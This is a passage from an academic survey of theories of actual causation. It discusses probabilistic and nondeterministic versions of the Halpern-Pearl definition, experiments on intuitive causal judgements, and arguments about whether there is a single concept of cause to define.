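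Modal profiles explain the disagreement over the railway switch well, since the two sides differ about whether there could have been a second train. They help less with the rock throwers. The three-variable and five-variable models can both be accurate relative to the same profile, but only the larger one distinguishes Suzy from Billy. So even a relativist needs a separate rule about when a model has enough variables.

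## What if the effect is left to chance, or the model has no equations?

In the models so far, Suzy's rock always hits and poison always kills. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) points out that most work on actual causation avoids probability. But if a cause only changes the chance of its effect, the effect might have occurred without it. For example, an unstable atom that decays after someone bombards it with neutrons might have decayed anyway.

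Replacing the but-for test with a test of whether one event raises the probability of another would miss some causes and wrongly count other events as causes. Suppose an operation to clear a blocked artery lowers a patient's risk of a heart attack over the coming year, but the strain of the operation brings one on. The operation caused a heart attack that it had made less likely. Billy's throw made the bottle more likely to shatter, because Suzy might have missed, but it was not a cause because she didn't miss.

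Defining probability raising by interventions solves the barometer case, but not the cases of the operation and Billy's throw. In Pearl's notation, P(E | do(X = x)) is the probability that E would have if we intervened to set X to x. Moving the barometer's needle by hand doesn't make a storm more likely. But the operation still lowers the probability of a heart attack, and Billy's throw still raises the probability of the shattering.

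### The HP definition with probabilities

Fenton-Glynn keeps the structure of the original HP definition and compares probabilities where it asks whether the effect would have occurred. As before, Z contains the candidate cause and the process leading to the effect, and W contains the other endogenous variables:

- PC1: X = x and φ both actually occurred.
- PC2: There is a way to divide the variables into Z and W, with X in Z, and there are values x′ and w′ that meet two conditions. Here p is the effect's probability without the cause, P(φ | do(X = x′, W = w′)):
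  - (a) P(φ | do(X = x, W = w′)) > p. With W at w′, the cause raises the probability of the effect.
  - (b) P(φ | do(X = x, W = w′, Z′ = z\*)) > p, where z\* stands for actual values and Z′ can be any part of Z. The probability is still higher with the cause when we put any part of the process back to its actual values.
- PC3: X is minimal. No smaller set of the events in X = x gives the same probabilities in PC2.

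The definition restores actual values only on the left-hand side of (b), where the cause is present, and W can take values that did not occur. If every probability is 0 or 1, PC2 reduces to the original AC2, so loading the gun that nobody fired again counts as a cause of the prisoner's death.

Fenton-Glynn's example adds chances to the story of the two mafia bosses, in which Corleone's man, Sonny, kills the police chief and Barzini's man, Turk, never fires:

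- If Corleone gives the order, Sonny shoots with probability 0.9, and his shot kills with probability 0.5.
- If Barzini gives the order and Sonny doesn't shoot, Turk shoots with probability 0.9, and his shot kills with probability 0.9.
- If Sonny shoots and misses, guards rush the chief away before Turk can fire.

With both orders, the probability of death is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.531. The table compares this with the other probabilities we need, ignoring negligible chances:

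| Order we test | What we hold fixed or restore | Probability of death with the order | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corleone's | nothing | 0.531 | 0.81 |
| Corleone's | Turk doesn't shoot | 0.45 | 0 |
| Corleone's | Turk doesn't shoot, and we restore Sonny's shot | 0.5 | 0 |
| Barzini's | nothing | 0.531 | 0.45 |
| Barzini's | we restore Turk's not shooting | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Corleone's order lowers the probability of death because it gives the job to the worse shot. But if we hold fixed that Turk doesn't shoot, the order raises the probability, so it is a cause. Barzini's order raises the probability only by making Turk more likely to shoot. Turk did not actually shoot, and once we restore that fact, the order makes no difference. (Fenton-Glynn writes that Barzini's order can pass PC2(a) only if we suppose that Corleone or Sonny did not act. The fourth row shows that it passes without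 this supposition, but it fails PC2(b) either way.)

The operation works like Corleone's order. If we hold fixed that the artery is clear, the operation only adds risk.

Some later work is stricter and only lets W be held at its actual values. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) states Fenton-Glynn's definition this way, and *Robot Pouring* (2025), which looks for the causes of a robot's spills, also holds variables off the path at their observed values. The score that Urbaniak and colleagues compute builds on the modified HP definition, which has the same restriction.

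The modified definition can do without AC2(b) because it holds W at its actual values. With chance, we still need condition (b) even when W is held there, because the process might have gone differently even if the cause and W had stayed the same. Without (b), the fourth row would make Barzini's order a cause.

Chance also changes the verdict on overdetermination. Suppose each arsonist's match has an independent 0.9 chance of burning down the forest. If we hold the second match lit, the first raises the probability of the fire from 0.9 to 0.99, so it is a cause by itself. If the second match were certain to burn down the forest, the first would make no difference. It seems odd that a tiny chance of failure should decide whether the first match is a cause by itself. The model also doesn't show whether one match went out before it reached the grass, unless we add a variable for that.

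A cause with several alternatives can raise the probability of an effect compared with one alternative and lower it compared with another. In another of Fenton-Glynn's examples, a patient has a 0.1 chance of recovering with no medicine, 0.9 with one dose and 0.5 with two. The doctor gives two doses, and the patient recovers. PC counts the two doses as a cause because they make recovery more likely than no medicine does. Fenton-Glynn prefers a contrastive version, on which giving two doses rather than none caused the recovery, but giving two rather than one did not, and the patient recovered despite it.

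### Equations that allow several outcomes

We can also represent chance without probabilities. Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, lets an equation return a set of permitted values instead of a single value. Suppose a patient is certain to die without treatment but may recover with it. Let X be 1 if the patient gets the treatment and Y be 1 if the patient recovers:

- Y = 0 if X = 0
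- Y is 0 or 1 if X = 1

A deterministic model would need a hidden variable that determines whether the treatment would work. It would then be true of any untreated patient either that treatment would have led to recovery or that it would not have. Beckers, like Lewis, rejects this. In the new model, the patient might have recovered with treatment and might not have.

In a deterministic acyclic model, the equations and the context fix all the actual values. When the effect is left to chance, two patients could have the same treatment in the same context, and only one might recover. We therefore have to supply the actual values separately and decide which ones to keep when we suppose that something had been different.

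If you bet on tails and the coin lands heads, you would clearly have won by betting on heads, because your bet doesn't affect the coin. The answer is less clear when the outcome is downstream of the intervention. Suppose Alice flips a coin and it lands heads. If we intervene to make her flip it, which she did anyway, must it still land heads?

On Fausto Barbero's account, the coin might land tails, because only variables that are not downstream of the intervention must keep their values. On Beckers's account, it must land heads, because a variable keeps its actual value whenever all its parents have their actual values. If any parent has a different value, the variable can take any value its equation permits. Beckers argues that Barbero's answer is really a prediction about Alice's next flip. A revised version of *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023),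 which defends Barbero's account, replies that only this account keeps causal statements predictive.

Beckers's rule seems better for actual causation, which concerns the flip that happened rather than the next one. Definitions that hold variables at their actual values also assume that doing so doesn't change what happened. That assumption can fail on Barbero's account, where setting variables to the values they already have could still change the outcome.

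The rule also affects the probability that an effect would have been absent without its cause, given that both occurred. Watson and Beckers (2026) study this probability in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*. Suppose that 60% of treated patients and 40% of untreated patients recover, with treatment assigned at random. If hidden variables determine every outcome, the probability that a treated patient who recovered would not have recovered without treatment could be anywhere from one third to 1. If the model leaves out no influence on recovery, Beckers's rule makes it exactly 0.6, the same as the probability that an untreated patient does not recover. But if an unobserved factor influences both treatment and recovery, the data again generally give only a range.

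### Causation by cutting arrows

Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, uses these models to define actual causation, including in deterministic cases. An effect depends on a cause if, with some other value of the cause, the effect might not have occurred. The cause is an actual cause if the effect depends on it in the model itself or in a simplified version with some arrows removed. When we remove an arrow, the equation then allows every value that the missing parent could have produced. In effect, we may remove an arrow only if:

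1. No path is left from that parent to the child.
2. The actual values of the remaining parents still guarantee the child's actual value.

In the rock-throwing example, we may remove the arrow from Billy's hit (BH) to the shattering (BS), because Suzy's hit (SH) guarantees the shattering. BS is then 1 if SH is 1, and either 0 or 1 otherwise. If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle might have survived, so her throw is a cause.

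Billy's throw is not a cause. When we test it, we may remove only the two arrows on his own path to the shattering. If we remove either one, his throw can't affect the bottle, and if we remove neither, the bottle shatters whether or not he throws.

The second condition requires sufficiency, which helps explain why the definition gives nearly the same verdicts as Beckers's earlier definition based on strong sufficiency. Both count each arsonist's match as a cause by itself, for example. They differ if Suzy doesn't throw, Billy breaks the bottle, and we add a variable for whether her aim would have been accurate. Only the earlier definition then counts her not throwing as a cause of the shattering.

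But "might" is a weak requirement, as Beckers's example of a patient who could have either of two treatments shows. Each treatment sometimes works. Suppose the patient gets the standard treatment and does not recover. The other treatment might have worked, so the standard treatment counts as a cause of the failure to recover. The other treatment would also have counted as a cause if the patient had received it and not recovered, although nothing in the model makes either treatment worse. Fenton-Glynn's definition avoids this result if the two treatments have the same chance of success. Beckers plans a probabilistic version.

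### Holding facts fixed in other frameworks

Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, carry the modified HP definition over to any framework that says which counterfactuals are true, such as Lewis's closest worlds. Where the modified definition holds variables at their actual values, theirs holds a true statement fixed. A is a cause of B if:

- AC1′: A and B are both true.
- AC2′: There is a true statement C, from a permitted set, such that if A had been false and C true, B would have been false.
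- AC3′: No weaker statement from the permitted set could replace A in AC2′.

This is close to Yablo's de facto dependence and has the same problem that if C can be any true statement, everything causes everything. Yablo relies on natural facts to avoid this, whereas Halpern and Pass let the user choose which statements are allowed as C. They prove that their definition agrees with the modified HP definition in causal models if C may only list the actual values of variables.

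With Lewis's closest worlds, C needs one more kind of statement. In the example of the two arsonists, the two lit matches together form a cause on the modified definition. But in the closest worlds where the matches are not both lit, one of them probably still is, so the forest burns. To get the right result, C must include the true statement "either both matches are lit or neither is", which forces us to suppose that neither match is lit.

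Without such statements, the verdict depends on what would most likely have happened instead. Halpern and Pass imagine Bob in a room with a bomb that only a 100-digit code can defuse. He runs away, and the bomb explodes. On the HP definition, running away is a cause of the explosion, because he could have entered the right code. On the new definition without these statements, running away is a cause only if he would have entered the right code had he stayed. The new verdict seems better for a 100-digit code, but Halpern and Pass think the HP verdict may be better for a one-digit code.

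The new definition also applies to causes that the HP definition excludes, such as beliefs and disjunctions, so "One arsonist or the other lit a match" can be a cause of the fire. It also allows backtracking. In one model, the closest world where Billy doesn't throw has a different background, in which Suzy doesn't throw either. The bottle survives there, so Billy's throw counts as a cause. If we add the actual background to C, Suzy still throws and Billy's throw no longer counts as a cause. The quality of the definition's verdicts therefore depends on the counterfactuals and permitted statements we give it.

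### A reactor that heats up over time

None of these definitions says how to handle an effect that builds up gradually. Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, use the situation calculus, a logic that describes a history as a sequence of actions, in a version where quantities can also change between actions. In their example, a nuclear reactor starts at −50 degrees, and we want to know what caused its core to reach 1,000 degrees:

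| Time in seconds | Event | Temperature at that time | Rise per second afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | a pipe ruptures | −50 | 35 |
| 15 | the cooling system fails | 300 | 100 |
| 20 | someone measures the radiation | 800 | 100 |
| 26 | someone repairs the pipe | 1,400 | 55 |

The core reaches 1,000 degrees at 22 seconds. The last event before that was the radiation measurement, which didn't affect the temperature. Under the first of the paper's two definitions, we work backwards from the effect. We find the interval between actions in which the effect came about and then lasted, then the condition driving the change, and then the action that brought about this condition. Here the condition is a ruptured pipe together with failed cooling, so the failure of the cooling system is the "primary cause".

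The second definition starts from the actions. An action contributes to an effect if it brings about a condition that lasts until the effect occurs. The primary cause is the action that contributes in the interval when the effect came about for good. Khan and colleagues prove that the two definitions always pick out the same action.

They also connect the definitions to the but-for test. We replace the primary cause with an action that does nothing and keep the other actions and their times the same. If the effect still occurs and has a new primary cause, we replace that too, and so on. In the reactor example, one replacement is enough, because without the cooling failure the core would have reached only 685 degrees by 26 seconds.

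If the repair had come at 40 seconds, the ruptured pipe alone would have heated the core to 1,175 degrees. The rupture would then have been a backup for the cooling failure, even though it happened first, and we would have to remove it too. Khan and colleagues prove that if no condition driving the change held at the start, then after all the replacements either the effect is gone or the remaining actions are no longer possible. They admit that this result doesn't show that their definition is correct, since a definition that always picked the last action would pass the same test.

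A primary cause is also narrower than an actual cause under the HP definitions. Without the pipe rupture, the core would have reached only 555 degrees by 26 seconds, so the rupture passes the but-for test in the original story, but it isn't the primary cause. Khan and colleagues leave indirect causes to later work.

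## Can intuitive judgements decide between the definitions?

Most arguments about definitions of actual causation rely on intuitive judgements about stories. For example, if a definition counts Billy's throw as a cause of the shattering, philosophers take this as a reason to reject it. Livengood, Sytsma and Rose, in *Following the FAD*, call the standard behind this the folk attribution desideratum, which requires a definition to agree with what ordinary people say about particular cases. They argue that Halpern, Pearl and Hitchcock all meant their definitions to meet it. L. A. Paul and Hall are more cautious, taking intuitions seriously as evidence but warning against treating them as beyond question.

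An intuitive judgement about a case can decide between two definitions only if they give different answers for that case. The judgement must also be about causation, not something close to it, such as blame. Many of the experiments fail one of these conditions.

### Who took the last pens?

In a 2008 experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, people read a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Both groups take them. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. People mostly agreed that the professor had caused the problem and denied that the assistant had.

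*Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes a later study with a second version of the story, in which professors are also allowed to take pens. People were significantly less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem in this version, although professors took pens in both.

In the model that Icard and colleagues use, the receptionist has a problem if and only if both people take a pen, so the problem depends on each person's action in the but-for sense. Lewis's theories, Hitchcock's active routes, all three HP definitions and strong sufficiency count both actions as causes, so the experiment can't help us choose between them. People's answers conflict with all these definitions if they were saying what caused the problem, but perhaps with none if they were picking which of two causes to mention.

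Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking of worlds does separate the two people, because a world where the professor leaves the pens alone is more normal than the actual one. But "normal" covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen. Livengood and colleagues tested the difference with another of Knobe's stories, about a computer that crashes if two people log in at once. Lauren and Jane both log in, though the company permits only Lauren to. Livengood and colleagues report that the updated HP definition, Hitchcock's self-contained networks and the ranking of worlds all fail to match people's answers in several variations of the story. They would repair the last two by ignoring what is typical and using only norms about what people may or should do.

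An experiment by Roxborough and Cumby gives them some support. In their version of the pens story, the assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while the professors were forbidden to but always did. People still tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not. But permission can't be the whole explanation, because what is typical also matters in stories where nobody breaks a rule.

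### When either event would be enough

Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice. He wins if the coin lands heads and the dice total more than 2. The coin lands heads, the dice total 12, and he wins. In a second version, the coin and dice land the same way, but he needs a total of more than 11. Both versions require the right coin result and the right dice total, yet people were less inclined to say that he won because of the coin in the second version, where the total he needed was unlikely.

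This result comes from *Causal Superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015), which also reports the same effect when someone breaks a rule. A motion detector goes off if two people are in a room, and Suzy and Billy both walk in. People rated Suzy as less of a cause if Billy was not supposed to be there. The effect disappeared when one person was enough to set off the detector, and when either the coin or the dice was enough to win the game.

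Icard and colleagues explain these results with a measure of causal strength. They suppose that people imagine alternatives to a candidate cause C, and imagine normal alternatives more often than abnormal ones:

- If they imagine C absent, they check whether the effect would have failed to occur with the other event as it actually was.
- If they imagine C present, they check whether the effect would have occurred while the other event, A, also varies.

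Let P(C) and P(A) be how often they imagine C and A happening. C's strength is 1 − P(C) + P(C)P(A) if the effect needs both events, and P(C) if either is enough. The table uses 0.9 for a normal event and 0.1 for an abnormal one, as illustrative values. We rate C in each row, and both events start out normal. For comparison, the fourth column applies Halpern and Hitchcock's idea that a cause is better if its best witness is more normal.

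| What the effect needs | Which event becomes abnormal | C's strength on the measure | Prediction from ranked worlds | C's rating in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both events | C | 0.91 → 0.99 | rises | rises |
| both events | A | 0.91 → 0.19 | falls | falls |
| either event | A | 0.9 → 0.9 | rises | no change |
| either event | C | 0.9 → 0.1 | rises | falls |

The ranking is wrong in the last two rows because its only witness is a world where neither event happens. Making either event abnormal makes that world more normal by comparison, so C should rank higher as a cause. The last row is the most informative because Icard and colleagues predicted its effect, which they call abnormal deflation, from their measure and then found it in two experiments.

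The measure also implies that breaking a rule should raise someone's rating more if the other person broke one too. With the same numbers, making C abnormal raises its strength by 0.08 when A is normal and by 0.72 when A is abnormal. Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*, tested this with 1,008 participants and found the predicted pattern.

These results suggest that people consider whether a cause was sufficient, as well as whether the effect depended on it, which gives some support to definitions based on sufficiency. But the measure doesn't replace a definition. Even when Suzy's rock arrives first, the measure gives some strength to Billy's throw, because his throw would have been enough to shatter the bottle.

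### Causing something, or being worth mentioning

Icard and colleagues list rival explanations of why norms affect these answers. People may want to blame someone and adjust their causal claims to fit. They may take "Who caused the problem?" as a question about responsibility. Or they may follow the conventions of conversation and mention the cause most useful to know about.

Some of the evidence fits the first two explanations well. In a study by Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong, people with opposing moral views about abortion and euthanasia also disagreed about what the people in the stories had caused. It would be odd if whether one thing caused another depended on the morality of abortion. The first two explanations don't fit the game with the coin and dice, because people don't blame coins.

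The third explanation can cover the game too. If Alex needed a very unlikely total, the dice are the surprising part and so the natural thing to mention. Blanchard and Schaffer can accept this, since they hold that norms affect which causes we select, not which events are causes. In the versions where Alex needs both results, he would have lost without heads, however likely the total he needed. The ratings therefore seem to be better evidence of how people compare causes than of which events are causes. This is a problem for using them to test definitions, most of which only classify events as causes or not.

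### Colliding balls, backups and votes

Experiments with moving objects avoid most questions of blame. In *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* (2021), Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues showed people clips in which one ball hits another, which then goes through a gate or misses it. The surer people were that the second ball would have missed without the collision, the more they agreed that the first ball caused it to go through.

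Some pairs of clips showed the same events but differed in what would have happened without the collision. People's ratings differed sharply within these pairs. This is good evidence against any account based only on the actual process. It doesn't decide between the definitions in causal models, because they all use counterfactuals in some form.

When a clip had several candidate causes, people's ratings also reflected whether a ball affected how the outcome came about and whether it was sufficient for the outcome. The first factor resembles Lewis's theory of influence, and the second resembles sufficiency accounts. A single test of dependence did not fit the ratings.

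Northcott's stories about backups test preemption more directly. People's answers vary from story to story, which counts against definitions based on structure alone, but only if the stories share a structure. The stories about a caught ball and a broken window differ in many ways, and a more detailed model might show that their structures differ too.

Gerstenberg, Halpern and Joshua Tenenbaum studied committee votes in *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios* (2015). Participants held a voter more responsible the closer that voter's choice came to deciding the outcome, and the more unexpected the vote was. The effect of closeness agrees with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which falls as more votes have to change before a given vote becomes decisive. But the participants judged responsibility rather than causation, so their answers don't settle whether one vote in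 a landslide is a cause or only part of one.

### A few cases out of billions

Even if people's answers were purely about causation, they might cover too few cases. In 2010, the philosopher Clark Glymour and colleagues objected that theories of actual causation rest on "induction from intuitions about an infinitesimal fraction of the possible examples and counterexamples". Dyrkolbotn (2017) quotes this objection in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* and agrees with its gist.

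A small calculation shows how large the problem is. Suppose an effect has n possible direct causes, and every variable has two values. The causes can then be set in 2ⁿ ways. An equation gives a value of the effect for each setting, so there are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ possible equations:

| Possible direct causes | Possible equations | Equations combined with actual values |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 64 |
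| 3 | 256 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 65,536 | about 1 million |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | about 137 billion |

Many of these cases differ only in the names of the variables or in which value we call 1. Even if we count such duplicates only once, more than 18 million cases remain in the last row. None of them has intermediate variables, which most of the hard examples need.

Several definitions agree about the familiar cases but disagree about others, so the familiar cases cannot decide between them, even if scientists also support general laws with few observations. An example with only five voters on a ranch produced verdicts that Halpern himself found wrong, and nothing in the case of Suzy and Billy would have led anyone to expect them.

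Another reply is that theorems cover every model at once. For example, Halpern's proof that any part of a modified HP cause is also an original HP cause holds for any number of variables. Such results show how the definitions are related, but we still need some other reason to prefer one of them.

Glymour and colleagues would give up the search for a sweeping definition and look for reliable indicators of actual causation instead. Dyrkolbotn would rather justify definitions with principles that people can agree on in advance. Under one of these, the principle of presumption, we may treat a possible cause as preempted only if we have independent evidence that it was.

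Dyrkolbotn applies the principle to a death from poison. One person gives Bob half a lethal dose, another gives him a full dose, and he dies. On the modified HP definition, the status of the half dose depends on what the second person could have done:

- If the second person could have given nothing, Bob would have survived on the half dose alone. The full dose is therefore a cause by itself, and the half dose is not even part of one.
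- If the second person's only alternative was another half dose, Bob would have died anyway. Both doses would have to change to save him, so each is part of a cause.

Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why the second person's unused options should affect what the first person's poison did. This is a good objection. It shows more than an intuition about one case would, because it identifies what the verdict wrongly depends on.

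But principles don't remove the need for cases. Beckers and Vennekens showed that Dependence, Transitivity and Asymmetry are each plausible but can't all be true. They relied on examples such as the railway switch to decide which one to give up. Dyrkolbotn's principle also gets much of its appeal from the poisoning example.

### Is there only one concept to define?

The search for a definition assumes that there is one relation to define. Fischer (2021), in *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, thinks there are at least three, and that the definitions we already have describe them well enough. They differ in what they let us do with the other variables:

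| Concept | Other variables | What it takes to prevent the effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| total cause | follow their equations | changing the cause alone | the officer's order to two marksmen |
| path-changing cause | may also be held at their actual values | changing the cause and stopping the backup | Trainee's shot |
| contributing cause | may also take values that did not occur, within the limits of the updated HP definition | changing each contributing cause | one arsonist's match |

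Every total cause is also a path-changing cause, and every path-changing cause is also a contributing cause. In the table, each example belongs to the narrowest concept that covers it.

Fischer argues that this explains cases where two events both seem to be causes but not equally so. When the gang member copies the leader's shot, the leader's shot is a total cause because the death depends on it, and the member's shot is only a contributing cause. The updated definition counts both shots as causes without distinguishing between them. The modified definition does distinguish between them, but only because it doesn't count the member's shot as even part of a cause. Fischer can say that both are causes, of different kinds. The same applies to the major and the sergeant if each can order an advance, order a retreat or say nothing.

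This is an advantage, and it makes much of the dispute between the HP definitions look unnecessary. But the antidote in unpoisoned coffee still counts as a contributing cause of Victim's survival, and most people would deny that it was a cause of any kind, so a pluralist has to say where the widest concept of cause ends.

In *Counterfactual Spaces*, Park, Yang and Icard draw a different lesson from the failure to agree. They think the problem is ill-posed without added assumptions about how observations relate to what would happen if we intervened. The usual definitions test whether the effect would still have occurred after an intervention, and in their view that is a different question from what caused the effect.

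Their example is a revision class. A student has a 64% chance of passing the exam if forced to attend and a 60% chance if prevented from attending. But if everyone is told beforehand that they will pass, nobody attends. Attendance and the result affect each other, so no acyclic model fits. One could answer that a promise made before the class is a different event from a result given after it, so a model with a variable for each has no loop.

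Park and colleagues leave the missing assumptions to future work. More assumptions of this kind probably would not end the dispute, because people can agree on every equation and actual value in the case of the gardener and the Queen and still disagree about whether the Queen was a cause. The statistician Philip Dawid sees no point in a theory of the causes of particular effects, since no data could confirm its claims. Park and colleagues disagree, because they think an idea so basic to human thought deserves a precise theory even if we can't test it.

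### Judging a definition by its use

Hitchcock and Woodward suggest asking what the concept of actual causation is for. Woodward compares causal thinking to a technology, which we can assess by how well it serves our purposes. Hitchcock and Knobe think claims about actual causes help us find what to change if we want a different outcome next time. This approach tries to explain our intuitions, and we may revise them if a different concept would work better.

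Fischer uses this approach to defend the three concepts. Someone who wants to prevent an effect needs to know whether removing one cause will be enough, and they can't learn this from a single word that covers all three kinds of cause.

It also makes better sense of the antidote case. An assassin who wants Victim dead has to add poison and remove the antidote, so it helps to know that survival depended on the two together. From this point of view, the updated definition's unpopular verdict is useful for deciding how to act.

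The approach gives a less welcome result for Suzy and Billy. Anyone who wants to save the bottle has to stop both, so for this purpose there is little reason to call only Suzy's throw a cause. Yet the main definitions are carefully designed to exclude Billy's throw.

The distinction matters more if we want to know who is responsible. If we punish people for the harm they did, we should punish only Suzy, because only she broke the bottle, but if the aim is to discourage throwing rocks at bottles, Billy deserves the same punishment. So a concept that is good for planning may be bad for assigning responsibility, and we may need different concepts depending on why we assign it.

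Beckers offers a different reason to care about dependence that holds when the backup is ignored. We are often unsure about the details of a model, which may only be the simplest one that fits our data, so it is useful to know which dependence relations hold in simplified versions of it. Beckers claims that actual causation consists of exactly these relations. The concept would then help us discover causal structure, as well as judge what happened once the structure is known. In their review of Halpern's *Actual Causality*, Rosenberg and Glymour describe the usual setting for these theories very differently, as one where we already know almost everything except which events were causes.

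For some purposes, the choice between definitions hardly matters. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) uses a notion of actual causation to model how people explain things to each other, but any definition will do as long as it counts both events as causes in cases of overdetermination. The updated HP definition and strong sufficiency both meet this condition. Hitchcock's original test doesn't, and the modified HP definition does only if we count parts of causes as causes.
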